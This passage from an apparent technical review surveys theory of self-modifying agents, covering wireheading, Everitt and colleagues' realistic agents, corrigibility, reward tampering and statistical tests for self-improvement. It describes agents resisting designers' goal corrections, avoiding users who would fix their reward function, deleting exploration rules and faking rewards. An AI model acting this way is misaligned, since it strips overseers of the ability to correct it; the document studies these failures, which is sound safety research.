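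Hibbard demonstrates the idea in a small world with three switches, two of which the agent can observe. The agent earns a utility of 1 whenever its action matches the third switch. The switches follow a regular pattern, except that one flips unexpectedly with a probability of 1% at each step, so the agent has to keep watching to make good guesses. It can overwrite its observations, but it would then miss the unexpected flips and guess less accurately. Hibbard proves that an agent with the correct model will therefore leave its observations alone. He argues informally that the agent is very likely to learn this model.

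This doesn't contradict Ring and Orseau, whose first three agents have utility functions that depend only on observations. An agent with a utility function like Hibbard's would also judge a rewrite by its predicted effects on the world, so it would gain nothing from a rewrite that only faked its inputs.

The proof covers one small example. The agent's motive to keep observing also depends on the world being random. Hibbard acknowledges that once an agent has an accurate model of a deterministic world, it has no further reason to value observation, because it can predict everything without looking.

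A designer must also describe the goal before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard suggests giving the agent descriptions, images and other specifications that it can later match to parts of the model. This requires some knowledge of the environment, and the match may fail. Even a correct match may not capture what the designer wants. An agent whose only goal is one person's health might lock that person indoors to prevent accidents, and it would choose rewrites of its own code that made it better at this.

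The agent's model can also be wrong. One of Heinisch's readers objected that a machine has only its sensory data to tell real utility from apparent utility. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts that the agent needs an accurate model, but argues that an inaccurate one would cause simpler and more serious failures first. For example, an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot itself while trying to dry its hair.

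An agent is "wireheading" when it stimulates its own reward directly. The term comes from experiments in which rats neglected food to activate a wire in their brains. Yampolskiy (2013) surveyed the proposed solutions in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* and concluded that wireheading remained unsolved for rational self-improving systems above a certain level of ability.

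## How must an agent value the future to rewrite itself well?

An agent chooses its rewrites well only if it predicts how its new program will act and judges the result by its current goal. Everitt and colleagues concluded this after comparing three agents with different value functions. A "hedonistic" agent replaces its goal with one that is always satisfied. An "ignorant" agent is indifferent to rewrites, including those that would ruin it. A "realistic" agent makes only harmless rewrites.

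### Actions that name the next policy

In their model, each action also sets the agent's next policy. In a parallel version, each action instead sets the agent's next utility function, which scores each step from 0 to 1, and the agent then follows the best policy for that function. Changing the utility function can produce any behaviour that changing the policy can, because every policy is the best one for some utility function. For example, the function could give 1 whenever the latest action is the one the policy would have taken, and 0 otherwise.

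However many names the agent has, some policies must lack one, and the agent can never switch to those. Suppose there is only one ordinary action and one percept, and the agent has two names to choose from. After one step there are two possible histories, one for each name it might have chosen. A policy picks one of the two names after each history, so there are at least four policies. With four names there would be four histories and at least 4⁴ = 256 policies. Policies also outnumber names when there are infinitely many names, by Georg Cantor's proof that a set always has more subsets than members.

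The best policy might not have a name, but Everitt and colleagues prove that a designer can always add one. The designer starts with the best policy for an agent that cannot modify itself, then adds a name for a policy that takes the same ordinary actions and always names itself as its successor. No policy in the enlarged model, which includes the new name, has a higher value.

### Three value functions

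Suppose that the agent has the goal u and the policy π, and considers an action that would give it the goal u′ and the policy π′. The three value functions are

$$Q_{\text{hedonistic}} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,u'(h') + \gamma\,V_{\pi}(h')\,\bigr]$$

$$Q_{\text{ignorant}} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,u(h') + \gamma\,V_{\pi}(h')\,\bigr]$$

$$Q_{\text{realistic}} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,u(h') + \gamma\,V_{\pi'}(h')\,\bigr]$$

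Here h′ is the history after the action and the next percept, and 𝔼 is the average over the percepts the agent considers possible. V is the value of everything that follows, which the agent calculates with the same formula. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes utility count less with each step of delay.

The hedonistic agent scores each later step by the goal it will have at that point, while the ignorant and realistic agents score every step by their present goal. The hedonistic and ignorant agents assume that their present policy will choose all their later actions. The realistic agent assumes that the policy it has named will choose them, until that policy names another, and so on.

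Standard AIXI is ignorant in this sense, because its formula assumes that AIXI will choose the best action at every later step. Everitt and colleagues say this is typical of agents whose designers assume that actions can never affect the agent itself. Ring and Orseau's formula is realistic, because it uses the action that the new code would choose.

### A chess player that can change its goal

Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess through a text interface. It types moves such as "Knight F3" and receives the state of the game and a reward between 0 and 1. Its goal is to maximize the latest reward. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that replaces this goal with one that assigns every outcome a value of 1.

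Suppose γ is 0.9 and normal play earns a reward of 0.6 a step. The discounted total is 0.6 + 0.54 + 0.486 + … = 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6. The new goal gives every move a reward of 1, so an agent that adopts it has no reason to play well, and its play earns only 0.1 a step under the old goal. That play is worth a total of 1 under the old goal, while any play is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 under the new one.

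| Agent | Policy it expects to follow | Goal it judges by | Value of rewriting | Value of not rewriting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | present | future | 10 | 6 | rewrites |
| Ignorant | present | present | 6 | 6 | either |
| Realistic | future | present | 1 | 6 | refuses |

These values start from the next step. The move the agent makes while changing its goal still earns 0.6, so the full realistic value of rewriting is 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5, compared with 6 for keeping the goal.

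### Why the hedonistic and ignorant agents go wrong

Everitt and colleagues prove in Theorem 14 that no policy has a higher hedonistic value than one that always sets the goal to "always 1", which gives a utility of 1 at every step. Utility can't exceed 1 at any step, so the discounted total can't exceed 1 / (1 − γ), and this policy reaches that limit whatever happens in the world.

The result also holds for a hedonistic agent that predicts its later actions correctly. The chess player could know exactly how badly it would play after the rewrite and still value the rewrite at 10. An agent therefore needs both to predict its own behaviour and to judge the rewrite by its present goal.

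After the rewrite, the agent might care only about surviving and keeping its new goal, which would make it hard for people to stop. Or it might not mind if they shut it down. Everitt and colleagues leave open which would happen.

Their Theorem 15 shows that the ignorant agent gives the same value to any two plans that differ only in the policy they would install. The plans involve the same ordinary action, so the agent expects the same percepts and gives them the same scores. It also assumes that its present policy will choose the later actions in both cases.

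The agent's choice then depends on how it breaks ties. If it picked the "always 1" command 1% of the time, its chance of still having its old goal after 100 steps would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. It might just as easily damage its own circuits. The ignorant agent judges by its present goal, as the argument for AIXI requires, but this doesn't help if it can't predict that a rewrite will change its behaviour.

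### Why the realistic agent makes only harmless rewrites

Theorem 16 is about an agent whose first policy, π₁, has the highest possible realistic value. Everitt and colleagues prove that, for every history h that the agent actually reaches,

$$Q_1\bigl(h, \pi_t(h)\bigr) = Q_1\bigl(h, \pi_1(h)\bigr)$$

where π_t is the policy in charge at step t and Q₁ is the realistic value by the agent's original goal. However often the agent has rewritten itself, its next action is as good by that goal as the one its first policy would have taken.

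The proof works forward one step at a time. Suppose the current policy is optimal and could name a new policy that plays as well as π₁ except after one unlikely reply from the opponent. After that reply, the rest of the agent's life would be worth 4 under the new policy and 6 under π₁. If the reply has a probability of 1%, naming the new policy instead of π₁ lowers the expected value by 0.9 × 0.01 × 2 = 0.018, so an optimal policy would not name it. The model gives every percept a positive probability, so any mistake the new policy would make at the next step lowers the expected value. The next policy must therefore be optimal at that step as well, and the same reasoning applies to the policy it names.

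The theorem covers only histories that the agent reaches. If the chess player always opens with its queen's pawn, it might adopt a program that plays terribly after opening with the king's pawn. This does no harm, because the new program will never be in that position.

For realistic agents, this supports the case against a separate self-improvement rule. The agent in the model can make any nameable rewrite at any time, with none forbidden or penalised, and it rejects the harmful ones just by comparing expected utilities. Everitt and colleagues see an advantage in not having to punish rewrites, because a blanket penalty would also discourage useful ones, and exceptions for these may be hard to write into the utility function.

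The theorem covers only changes to the utility function, not to the percepts that go into it, so the agent could still fake its reward. Everitt and colleagues point out that the chess player could keep its goal and alter the chess program to send it a high reward.

### Why an optimal agent has nothing to improve

A realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy won't harm itself by rewriting its code, but it can't improve itself that way either. On the histories it reaches, every rewrite it makes has exactly the same value as keeping its code.

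A single unchanging policy can do anything a series of rewrites can. Suppose an agent plans to play chess with program A for ten moves and then install program B. A policy that never rewrites itself could contain both programs and switch from A to B after ten moves. It would take the same ordinary actions after the same percepts, so it would earn the same utility. Everitt and colleagues prove that every policy in their model has an equivalent that never rewrites itself. Being able to rewrite itself therefore never raises the highest value an agent can reach, and an optimal agent already reaches that value.

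The argument for AIXI works only if some available rewrite is better than the present code. In this model, no rewrite is better if the agent starts optimal. Suppose instead that the chess player's first policy earned only 0.4 a step, or 4 in total. A rewrite that raised the total to 6 would be worth making, but the theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes an optimal first policy. To find the best rewrite, an agent would also have to work out how well each possible policy would play. If it could do this perfectly, it could have used the best policy from the beginning.

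Faster code doesn't increase the agent's utility either. Utility in the model depends on ordinary actions and percepts, not on the computation between them. If one program needs an hour to choose a move and another needs a second to choose the same move, both have a value of 6. The realistic agent may switch to the faster one, but only to break a tie. Unlike the Gödel Machine, it can't count the time it saves as a gain.

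A chess clock would give the agent a reason to prefer faster code, because the slow program would lose games on time. But the agent's percepts would then depend on which program was running, and the model rules this out. Wyeth and Hutter see a similar difficulty with a more recent variant of AIXI. That variant still has unlimited computation, so they consider its treatment of repeated self-improvement an open question.

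Agents that people could build would start with imperfect policies, so they could gain from rewriting themselves. But the theorem's guarantee wouldn't apply to them, as *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows for agents that don't always choose the best action.

### Hibbard's earlier result

Hibbard had already proved that an ideal agent would not rewrite itself. His agent also chooses an action and its next policy together, picking the pair with the highest expected utility. If several pairs tie, it picks one that keeps its present policy.

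The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent preferred to switch to another policy. That policy would have to do better than the present one after at least one possible observation, which would require it to choose a better pair of action and next policy there. This is impossible because the present policy already chooses the best available pair after every history.

Hibbard assumes that the environment can neither read nor change the agent's program, and that the discount factor stays constant. His book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* also assumes that the agent has enough computing resources to calculate the values exactly.

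Hibbard's result depends heavily on his tie-breaking convention, under which an agent keeps its code when a rewrite offers no gain. He justifies the convention by asking why an agent would go to the effort of changing itself for nothing, and he compares it to the Gödel Machine's requirement that a rewrite have strictly higher utility. But Everitt and colleagues point out that his result also holds for ignorant agents, which see every rewrite as a tie and so would keep their code without understanding what the rewrite would do.

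Hibbard's convention that an agent rewrites itself only for a strict gain is a very simple self-improvement rule. Everitt and colleagues show that the realistic agent can do without this rule, because every optimal policy makes only harmless modifications, however it breaks ties. Hibbard proved that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. Everitt and colleagues' result is more useful for safety, because a designer may not know which of several optimal policies the agent will follow.

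Both results allow the agent to keep learning. But an agent can't use its present prediction model to see that a different one would be more accurate. Suppose the chess player believes its opponent will answer a certain move with a blunder 80% of the time, when the true figure is 50%. A program with the true figure might avoid the move. The agent would consider that a mistake, given its present beliefs, so it has no reason to install the program. It can still correct the 80% by watching how its opponent replies, because updating beliefs from past observations is part of its fixed design. Hibbard therefore doesn't count better predictions as a rewrite.

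Observation doesn't help AIXI to correct a dogmatic prior in this way, and a program with a better prior would look worse to it.

### What the model assumes

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows what each of its rewrites would do. When the chess player types the command, it already knows how it will play afterwards. A real agent would have to learn this, which is difficult before its first rewrite. They say an important next step is to replace this assumption with a general ability to learn about rewrites.

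They also assume that neither percepts nor utility depend on rewrites except through the agent's later actions. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) splits this assumption into three parts, for the case in which an agent can change the reward function it uses to calculate its utility:

- The reward function is private, so it has no direct effect on the world. If others could read it, the agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate.
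- The reward function carries no information about what will happen next. Otherwise, the agent might change it just to learn something from the user's reaction.
- Rewards depend on the state of the world and not on which reward function the agent has. An agent that valued having a particular reward function might change the one it has for that reason alone.

The privacy assumption excludes Soares's Botworld game and the Simpleton Gambit, because in both, something outside the agent reads its program. A realistic agent that trusted the gambit's offer would accept it, but the rewrite would not be harmless in the sense of Theorem 16, because the simpleton would not choose well if the rewards stopped.

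The robot whose teacher rewarded it for installing the "left" program is another exception. The reward made AIXI prefer the harmful rewrite, whereas Theorem 15 would predict indifference. Hibbard's tie-breaking convention would not have prevented this, because AIXI expected a strict gain from the rewrite.

Finally, the model has a clear boundary between the agent and its environment, and a rewrite is always a special kind of action. Tětek and colleagues point out that when an agent is part of its environment, it may be impossible to define which changes count as self-modification.

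### When designers want the agent to change

The realistic agent protects its original goal even if the designers made a mistake in writing it. Suppose they try to replace the chess player's goal with a better one, and its play under the new goal would also be worth only 1 by the old goal. The agent would compare 1 with 6 and resist, as it did when it refused the "always 1" command. Everitt and colleagues list this as a problem of corrigibility, the property of accepting correction.

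An agent that can't prevent a correction may still plan around it. One of Heinisch's readers described an agent that chooses A or B twice, while a program changes its goal between the two choices:

| Choices | Value by the original goal | Value by the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 10 | −1 |
| A, then B | −1 | 10 |
| B, then A | 0 | 0 |
| B, then B | 1 | 1 |

An ignorant agent chooses A first because it expects to choose A again and get 10. But its new goal makes it choose B second, so it ends up with −1 by its original goal. A realistic agent foresees that it will choose B second whatever it does first, so it chooses B first and gets 1. If the new goal is the one the designers want, the ignorant agent serves them better, because A followed by B is worth 10 by that goal.

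*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* bases a design on this advantage of ignorance. It describes a small grid in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the agent's initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also change the function by stepping on certain tiles.

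An ordinary reinforcement learning agent makes both objects rewarding and collects both. A realistic agent avoids the user and the tiles and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that plans as if its present reward function will control all its later actions has no reason to avoid the user or to step on the tiles. It passes the user while working, gets the correction and collects diamonds. But like the ignorant agent, it has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents. Designers therefore have to decide whether it is more important for the agent to guard its goal or to let people change it.

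*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) changes the goal instead of the way the agent plans. It takes any goal that doesn't include its own preservation as an end in itself and constructs a version that leads the agent to accept updates.

A similar problem arises when designers want an agent to learn its goal over time. If learning works by replacing one utility function with another, a realistic agent has an incentive to stop it. Each replacement makes the agent's later actions worse by the standard of its first goal, so it gains by rewriting itself into an agent that no longer learns new goals.

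One solution is to give the agent a single goal that allows for uncertainty. The agent keeps a set of possible utility functions, gives each one a probability based on what it has observed, and maximises their weighted average. As *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* points out, this average is itself a fixed utility function. Suppose rocks and diamonds are equally likely to be the right target, and collecting the right one is worth 6 and the wrong one nothing. If the agent guesses, it expects 3. If it first spends one step asking the user, earning nothing meanwhile, it expects 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, where 0.9 is the discount for the delay. The agent therefore asks, as long as it trusts the answer.

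Exploration can also conflict with realistic valuation. Everitt and colleagues warn that if designers add a rule that makes a realistic agent explore, the agent may rewrite itself to remove the rule, because exploration usually lowers expected utility by the agent's own estimates.

This affects the proposal to escape a dogmatic prior with Thompson sampling, in which an agent sometimes acts on an unlikely hypothesis. In the earlier example, the agent valued its present policy at 0.5 and a useful rewrite at only about 0.01. Every time the sampling made it try the rewrite, it would expect to lose about 0.49. A realistic agent that could edit its sampling code would therefore delete that code and never discover that the rewrite was worth 1.

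## What changes when computation is limited?

An agent with limited computation can gain a lot from rewriting itself, but it can also choose a series of rewrites that ruins it. It easily satisfies the argument's fourth premise, that some available rewrite is better than its present code. It has difficulty satisfying the third, that it can compute or at least estimate the values it compares.

Suppose a chess program can search five moves ahead and is evaluating a rewrite that would let it search seven. To calculate the rewrite's exact value, it would have to determine which moves the new program would choose. It could do this by searching seven moves ahead itself, but if it had time for that, it wouldn't need the rewrite. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* describes the same difficulty for agents in general. An agent can't use its limited resources to work out what it would compute with greater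 ones, and its environment keeps changing while it slowly simulates the result.

### The cost of deciding how long to think

Estimating the value of a rewrite takes time that the agent could use for something else. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald defined the value of a computation in 1991. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes it as the expected improvement in the quality of the agent's decision, minus the cost of computing.

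In the earlier example, a conclusive trial of the rewrite raised the expected total from 6 to 7.4, so the trial was worth running if it took less than 1.4 from that total. But calculating the 1.4 also takes time. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) points out that whenever an agent adds a level of reasoning to control how much computation the level below uses, the new level uses computation too, so the regress never ends.

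*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2015) gives the example of a Mars rover planning its next move as a sandstorm approaches. More planning leads to a better decision, but the storm may damage the rover in the meantime. Lin treats planning as an action. At every step, the rover either runs its planning program a little longer, while the weather changes, or takes the action that the program currently recommends. Deciding optimally when to do each is a larger planning problem, which covers the state of the planning program as well as the state of the world.

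Lin proves that the larger problem is at most polynomially harder than the original, so the extra time does not grow exponentially. But solving it still takes longer than solving the original problem, on which the rover was trying to save time. To set up the larger problem, the rover may have to run its planning program to the end, and by then it already has its plan. It would also need to know in advance how the program's recommendations will change. It would then have to divide its time between planning and deciding how long to plan, which is an even larger problem. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* shows that three basic problems of this type are computationally hard, but doesn't conclude that they should be abandoned.

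In practice, a shortcut stops the regress. Lin's method assumes that the agent will think for one more step and never again, which makes the value of thinking much easier to estimate. The agent repeats the estimate at every step, so it can think for longer than one step. Lin reports that the method worked well in experiments. But the shortcut can make an agent stop too soon. Suppose the trial of the rewrite has two stages, each of which lowers the agent's payoff by 0.4, and the first stage reveals nothing by itself. The whole trial is worth 7.4 − 0.8 = 6.6, more than the 6 for keeping the old code. An agent that looks only one stage ahead expects 6 − 0.4 = 5.6 from starting the trial, so it never starts.

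A designer has to supply the first such shortcut, because an agent can't choose its first method of choosing. The Gödel Machine counts computing time in its utility but begins with a fixed schedule for its proof search, and AIXItl stops each of its programs after t steps. An agent needs limits like these for every kind of action, even if it can never change its code, so they aren't self-improvement rules. Because of the regress, a bounded agent can't derive its whole design from expected reward, but it doesn't follow that rewrites need a separate test.

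### When the environment computes the agent

In "Space-Time Embedded Intelligence", Orseau and Ring avoid the regress by evaluating programs from outside. They ask which program a designer should install at the start, given that the world will then run it.

One approach starts from Russell's idea of bounded optimality, which compares the programs that a particular machine can run. Each program gets a fixed amount of time per step, such as 0.01 seconds, and if it hasn't chosen an action by then, the machine outputs a default one. The best program has the highest average utility over all the environments, weighted by their probabilities. AIXI would do badly on such a machine because it would compute forever and never choose an action.

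Orseau and Ring then let the program replace itself. At each step, it must output an action and the program for the next step, within a fixed limit on time and memory. It receives only the latest observation, so it must store any information it will need later in the next program, which makes learning a form of rewriting. The best program in this setting is computable, but its definition is not, so no general procedure can identify it.

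Orseau and Ring then combine their earlier models, letting the environment read and change both the agent's program and its memory, so the agent no longer needs separate channels for actions and observations. Such an agent could predict, for example, that its designers will give it new sensors or more efficient code. Orseau and Ring write that AIXI, AIXItl and the Gödel Machine can't make such predictions even in principle, although AIXI does have hypotheses in which its outputs stop having any effect.

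Shared storage also means that no agent can eventually do as well as every other agent in every environment. For any agent, there is an environment that detects its code and always gives it a reward of 0, while always giving every other agent a reward of 1.

In the last step, Orseau and Ring remove the infinitely fast device that ran the agent's program in those models, and the environment itself computes the agent. The model no longer needs a time limit, because the environment determines how much computation the agent gets. The agent may also be able to improve the physical machine that runs it, for instance by repairing a cooling fan. The best initial program is then

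$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{l}} V(\pi_1)$$

$$V(\pi_{1:t}) = \sum_{\pi_{t+1}} \rho(\pi_{t+1} \mid \pi_{1:t})\,\bigl[\gamma_{t+1}\,u(\pi_{1:t+1}) + V(\pi_{1:t+1})\bigr]$$

Here π₁ is the initial program, and Πˡ is the set of programs no longer than l bits. The sequence π₁:ₜ records the contents of the agent's part of the world at every step up to t. The distribution ρ gives the probability of the next contents, u scores the sequence so far, and γ is the weight of that score. The limit l represents the amount of code the designers are prepared to write. It applies only to the initial program, so the agent can grow beyond it later.

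AIXI's formula takes a maximum at every step because AIXI chooses every action, whereas Orseau and Ring's formula takes only one maximum, over initial programs. After that, the world computes the agent's decisions, and V averages over them like any other events. Orseau and Ring conclude that only the programmers make a genuine choice, although the programmers are part of the world too.

They illustrate the idea with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. The agent is a square of cells, and its utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders can enter the square and destroy the heart. The best initial program is the arrangement of cells whose heart survives longest on average. That arrangement may need to detect and avoid gliders, but the formula doesn't specify how.

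### What the formula leaves open

The formula defines the best self-improver by its results and leaves open how that program evaluates rewrites. Suppose the designers have four programs. The first never rewrites itself and has a value of 6. The second installs any rewrite that looks better and has a value of 5. The third carefully estimates the value of each rewrite and has a value of 7. The fourth waits for proof that a rewrite is better and has a value of 6.5. The formula selects the third. In a world where most bad rewrites are fatal and proofs are short, it might select the fourth. Whether the best program contains a separate self-improvement rule therefore depends on ρ and u.

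Orseau and Ring also avoid a problem of self-reference by evaluating programs from outside. An agent that is part of the world changes the world by thinking, so a complete prediction of the world would have to include the act of making that prediction. Their formula only compares the scores of programs, and the best program will reason about itself to whatever extent raises its score. But designers still have to find that program, and they have limited computation too when they try to calculate V.

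Wyeth and Hutter object that Orseau and Ring's model assumes too little. To them, it seems to capture all the problems of an agent inside its world, but they are not convinced that it is a useful theory of intelligence. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* objects more specifically that the model gives no way to calculate ρ. AIXI starts with a definite prior and updates it with each percept, but in this model ρ represents the whole universe, and the model has no separate observations from which to learn it. Orseau and Ring acknowledge how little anyone knows about ρ.

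These objections are fair if the aim is to build an agent or predict what it will do. The definition is still useful because it gives "best" a precise meaning for a bounded agent that can rewrite itself. For any particular ρ, u and l, the best program either uses a separate rule or doesn't, even if nobody can calculate which.

### How small errors can grow

An agent that almost always makes good choices can still rewrite itself into one that makes terrible choices. Everitt and colleagues showed that a realistic agent makes only harmless rewrites if it starts with an optimal policy. Tětek and colleagues add four kinds of imperfection to the same model. In the table, γ is the agent's discount factor and ε is the size of its error. The greatest possible value is 1 / (1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

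| Imperfection | Upper limit on the loss | Limit if γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's choices are worth up to ε less than the best ones | the smaller of ε / γ^(t−1) and 1 / (1 − γ), at step t | 0.01 at step 1, 10 from step 67 |
| Its utility function is wrong by up to ε | 2ε / (1 − γ) | 0.2 |
| Its probabilities for the next percept are wrong by up to ε | 2 / (1 − γ) − 2 / (1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 1.65 |
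| It discounts the future too heavily | about (2γ\*^k − 1) / (1 − γ\*), where γ\* is the correct factor and γ^k = ½ | about 87 out of 100 if γ\* = 0.99 |

Only errors in choosing actions can grow through self-modification. With these numbers, the limit on the loss rises from 0.01 at the first step to about 0.1 after 22 steps, 1 after 44 and the full 10 after 66.

The growth comes from discounting. At the first step, the agent gives step 67 a weight of 0.9⁶⁶, or about 0.001. Losing everything from step 67 onwards lowers the agent's value at the first step by slightly less than 0.01, so an agent with a margin of error of 0.01 could accept that loss. Tětek and colleagues describe a series of policies, each of which specifies the next, that act perfectly up to some step and then take the worst action forever. Such an agent could start on this kind of series and act perfectly for 66 steps. At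 step 67, the loss is no longer small, but the agent is now running a policy that will never correct it. An agent that can't rewrite itself, and whose program always comes within 0.01 of the best choice, never loses more than 0.01 at any step.

The limit applies to the average loss over possible percepts, so a particular agent can lose far more, and sooner. For example, it might install a program that works well unless the first percept is one with a probability of 0.001. If that percept appears, the program earns nothing from then on, and the agent loses 9. The expected loss is 0.009, so an agent with an error of 0.01 might accept the program.

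Errors in the agent's knowledge don't grow in this way. An agent with a slightly wrong utility function or slightly wrong probabilities still rejects every rewrite that looks worse by its own standard. As long as it always finds the best action by that standard, it can lose no more than it could without self-modification.

Its losses can still be large. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent prefers a reward of 1 in each of the next seven steps (worth 5.2) to a reward of 1 in every later step (worth 4.8). If the correct factor is 0.99, the two options are worth 6.8 and 93.2. The agent chooses the much worse option, but it would make the same choice if it couldn't change its code.

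These results matter for approximations of AIXI because limited computation often prevents an agent from finding the best action, and this kind of error can grow. Discounting makes the problem worse, because an agent might discount heavily just to keep its calculations manageable while its designers care equally about every year. If γ is 0.5, the upper limit on the loss doubles at every step. If the designers discount the future as much as the agent does, this growth doesn't matter, because the loss, discounted back to the first step, never exceeds ε.

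Tětek and colleagues calculate worst cases and do not claim that every imperfect agent will deteriorate. They assume that the agent can rewrite itself in any way at any time and that nobody corrects it. They leave open whether an agent that knew about its own errors would be more reluctant to rewrite itself. That knowledge might not help, because the agent could make the same errors when reasoning about it.

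### Learning what more computation is worth

A bounded agent could also estimate the value of a rewrite from experience. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* describes a "self-modeling agent" that learns how its actions, including changes to its resources, have affected its results.

The agent looks back over its history and calculates how much utility followed each action. If it took an action at step i and the present step is t, the value it records for that action is

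$$\text{value}(i) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma^{\,t-i+1}} \sum_{j=i}^{t} \gamma^{\,j-i}\,u_j$$

where u_j is the utility at step j. The fraction in front makes recent and distant actions comparable by scaling each sum up to what it would be if the agent's life went on forever. If γ is 0.9 and the agent earns a steady 0.6 a step, the value is 6 whether ten steps have passed or a hundred.

The agent then learns a model that predicts these values from its actions, and takes the action with the highest predicted value. Suppose it has added memory to its computer several times and afterwards received a reward of about 0.8 per step instead of 0.6. The model will predict a value of about 8 for adding memory and 6 for leaving the computer alone. The agent can make this comparison without simulating the larger computer.

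Hibbard gives chess as an example of how this could work. Ferreira found an approximate relationship between how far ahead a chess program searches and its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength. Programmers can use this relationship to predict how well an improved program will play before they build it.

The agent can't learn about a type of rewrite that it has never tried, so Hibbard adds a training period. At first, the agent only observes while other, safe agents act. Its designers then force it to improve itself in various ways, expose it to damage, and make it protect itself, so that it learns how each of these affects its results. After that, it chooses its own actions. The design has no special test for rewrites, but it checks all actions. If an action raises the agent's utility by making people easier to please, the agent records the action's value as zero.

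Learning from experience helps most with familiar changes, such as adding memory or speed. The agent may learn little from earlier upgrades about a completely new algorithm, and it can't learn from a rewrite that destroys it. It may also credit an upgrade with a gain that had another cause, such as an easier task. Learning the model also takes a lot of computation, so any real version of the agent would have to approximate it.

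### Does a cautious test help?

An agent that installs whichever rewrite looks best tends to choose rewrites it has overestimated. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) measures this problem in agents that rewrote their own prompts, memory, tools and workflows, but not the language models they ran on. When the agents kept every version that scored higher on validation tasks, on average 45.59% of the changes they accepted brought no real improvement or made them worse.

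*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Gödel Machine's proof with a strict statistical test. The designer chooses a limit, such as 5%, on the probability that the agent will ever accept a change that isn't an improvement. Each test uses part of this allowance. In one scheme, the kth test gets 0.05 / (k(k + 1)), which is 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and 0.045% for the tenth. However many tests the agent runs, these amounts never total more than 5%. The guarantee requires valid new evidence for each test and a fixed measure of performance, and the agent must not be able to rewrite the test.

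Wu and colleagues tried the method on a program for numerical integration, with 2,000 runs of 40 proposed changes each. They compared it with a quick check that accepted a change if it did better on eight sampled tasks:

| Method | Runs with at least one change that was no improvement | Tasks solved at the end | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Strict test | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
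| Reject every change | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

The strict test gave a slightly better result than the quick check but needed about 8.9 times as many comparisons. The quick check made mistakes in most runs but still achieved most of the improvement. When the program had to meet a higher standard of accuracy, the quick check made no mistakes and reached the same result as the strict test with about a third of the comparisons.

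A strict test can also reject useful changes. In four simulated settings, Wu and colleagues compared their method with an ordinary test that allowed a 5% error rate each time it was used. Their method made fewer mistakes but ended with lower utility in all four settings. In one, it accepted an average of 5.03 useful changes per run, compared with 5.36 for the ordinary test. Nearly all the mistakes it avoided would have been accepting changes that had no effect.

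Small improvements are especially hard to confirm. In the simulations, a change with a modest benefit had a 28.7% chance of passing at the 5% level, but only a 4.6% chance at the stricter level used for the tenth test. The number of comparisons needed to guarantee a given chance of acceptance grows with the inverse square of the improvement, so an improvement a tenth as large can take a hundred times as many comparisons to confirm. Wu and colleagues also prove that if there is a limit to how strong the evidence from each test can be, the agent will accept only finitely many changes, even if it runs forever.

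Gao and colleagues use a less strict standard, limiting the expected proportion of accepted changes that are unacceptably bad instead of the chance of ever accepting one. Each accepted change allows later tests to be less strict, and the designer can permit small losses. A language model also uses the history to assign more of the error allowance to promising changes. With this method, 2.78% of accepted changes brought no improvement. The agents' scores rose by an average of 24.84 percentage points, more than with any other method compared.

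A cautious test can therefore help a bounded agent without preventing much improvement. But the agents in these experiments did worse without the test partly because they treated noisy scores as accurate. An agent that calculated expected reward properly would allow for the noise by discounting surprisingly high scores.

A test of present performance can also miss harm that appears later. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) points out that a rewrite can raise an agent's immediate utility and still damage its ability to learn. For example, the rewrite might let the agent choose from such a wide range of models that it can fit random noise as easily as real patterns. A proof of immediate improvement would not exclude this rewrite, but Schmidhuber's target theorem could, because it compares utility over the rest of the machine's life.

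How strict a test should be depends on how much harm a bad rewrite does. Suppose 20 of 100 proposed rewrites are good. A loose test accepts 16 of the good ones and 20 of the bad ones, while a strict test accepts 10 good ones and 2 bad ones. If each good rewrite gains 1 and each bad one loses 1, the loose test totals −4 and the strict test 8. If the agent can quickly undo a bad rewrite and loses only 0.1 each time, the totals are 14 and 9.8, so the loose test is better. An agent that knew these figures could choose the test with the higher expected reward. A bounded agent has to estimate them, and if it underestimates the harm from bad rewrites, it will choose the loose test when it needs the strict one.

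## Can a universal agent predict its own behaviour?

A universal agent can predict its own behaviour if it predicts in probabilities and can consult a reflective oracle. This is an idealised device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. It lets an agent consider successors as powerful as itself, which standard AIXI cannot do. Some of these agents can still choose bad rewrites, because they plan as if they will always make the best choice later, regardless of what they predict about themselves.

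### The program that does the opposite

Suppose someone claims that a predictor can tell, for any program, whether it will print 0 or 1. We can write a program D that runs the predictor on D's own text and then prints the digit that the predictor did not output. The predictor is therefore wrong about D, unless it never answers.

More computing power doesn't solve the problem. A predictor with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether an ordinary program will ever stop, could predict every ordinary program. But it can't in general predict programs that also have a halting oracle, and D could be one of them.

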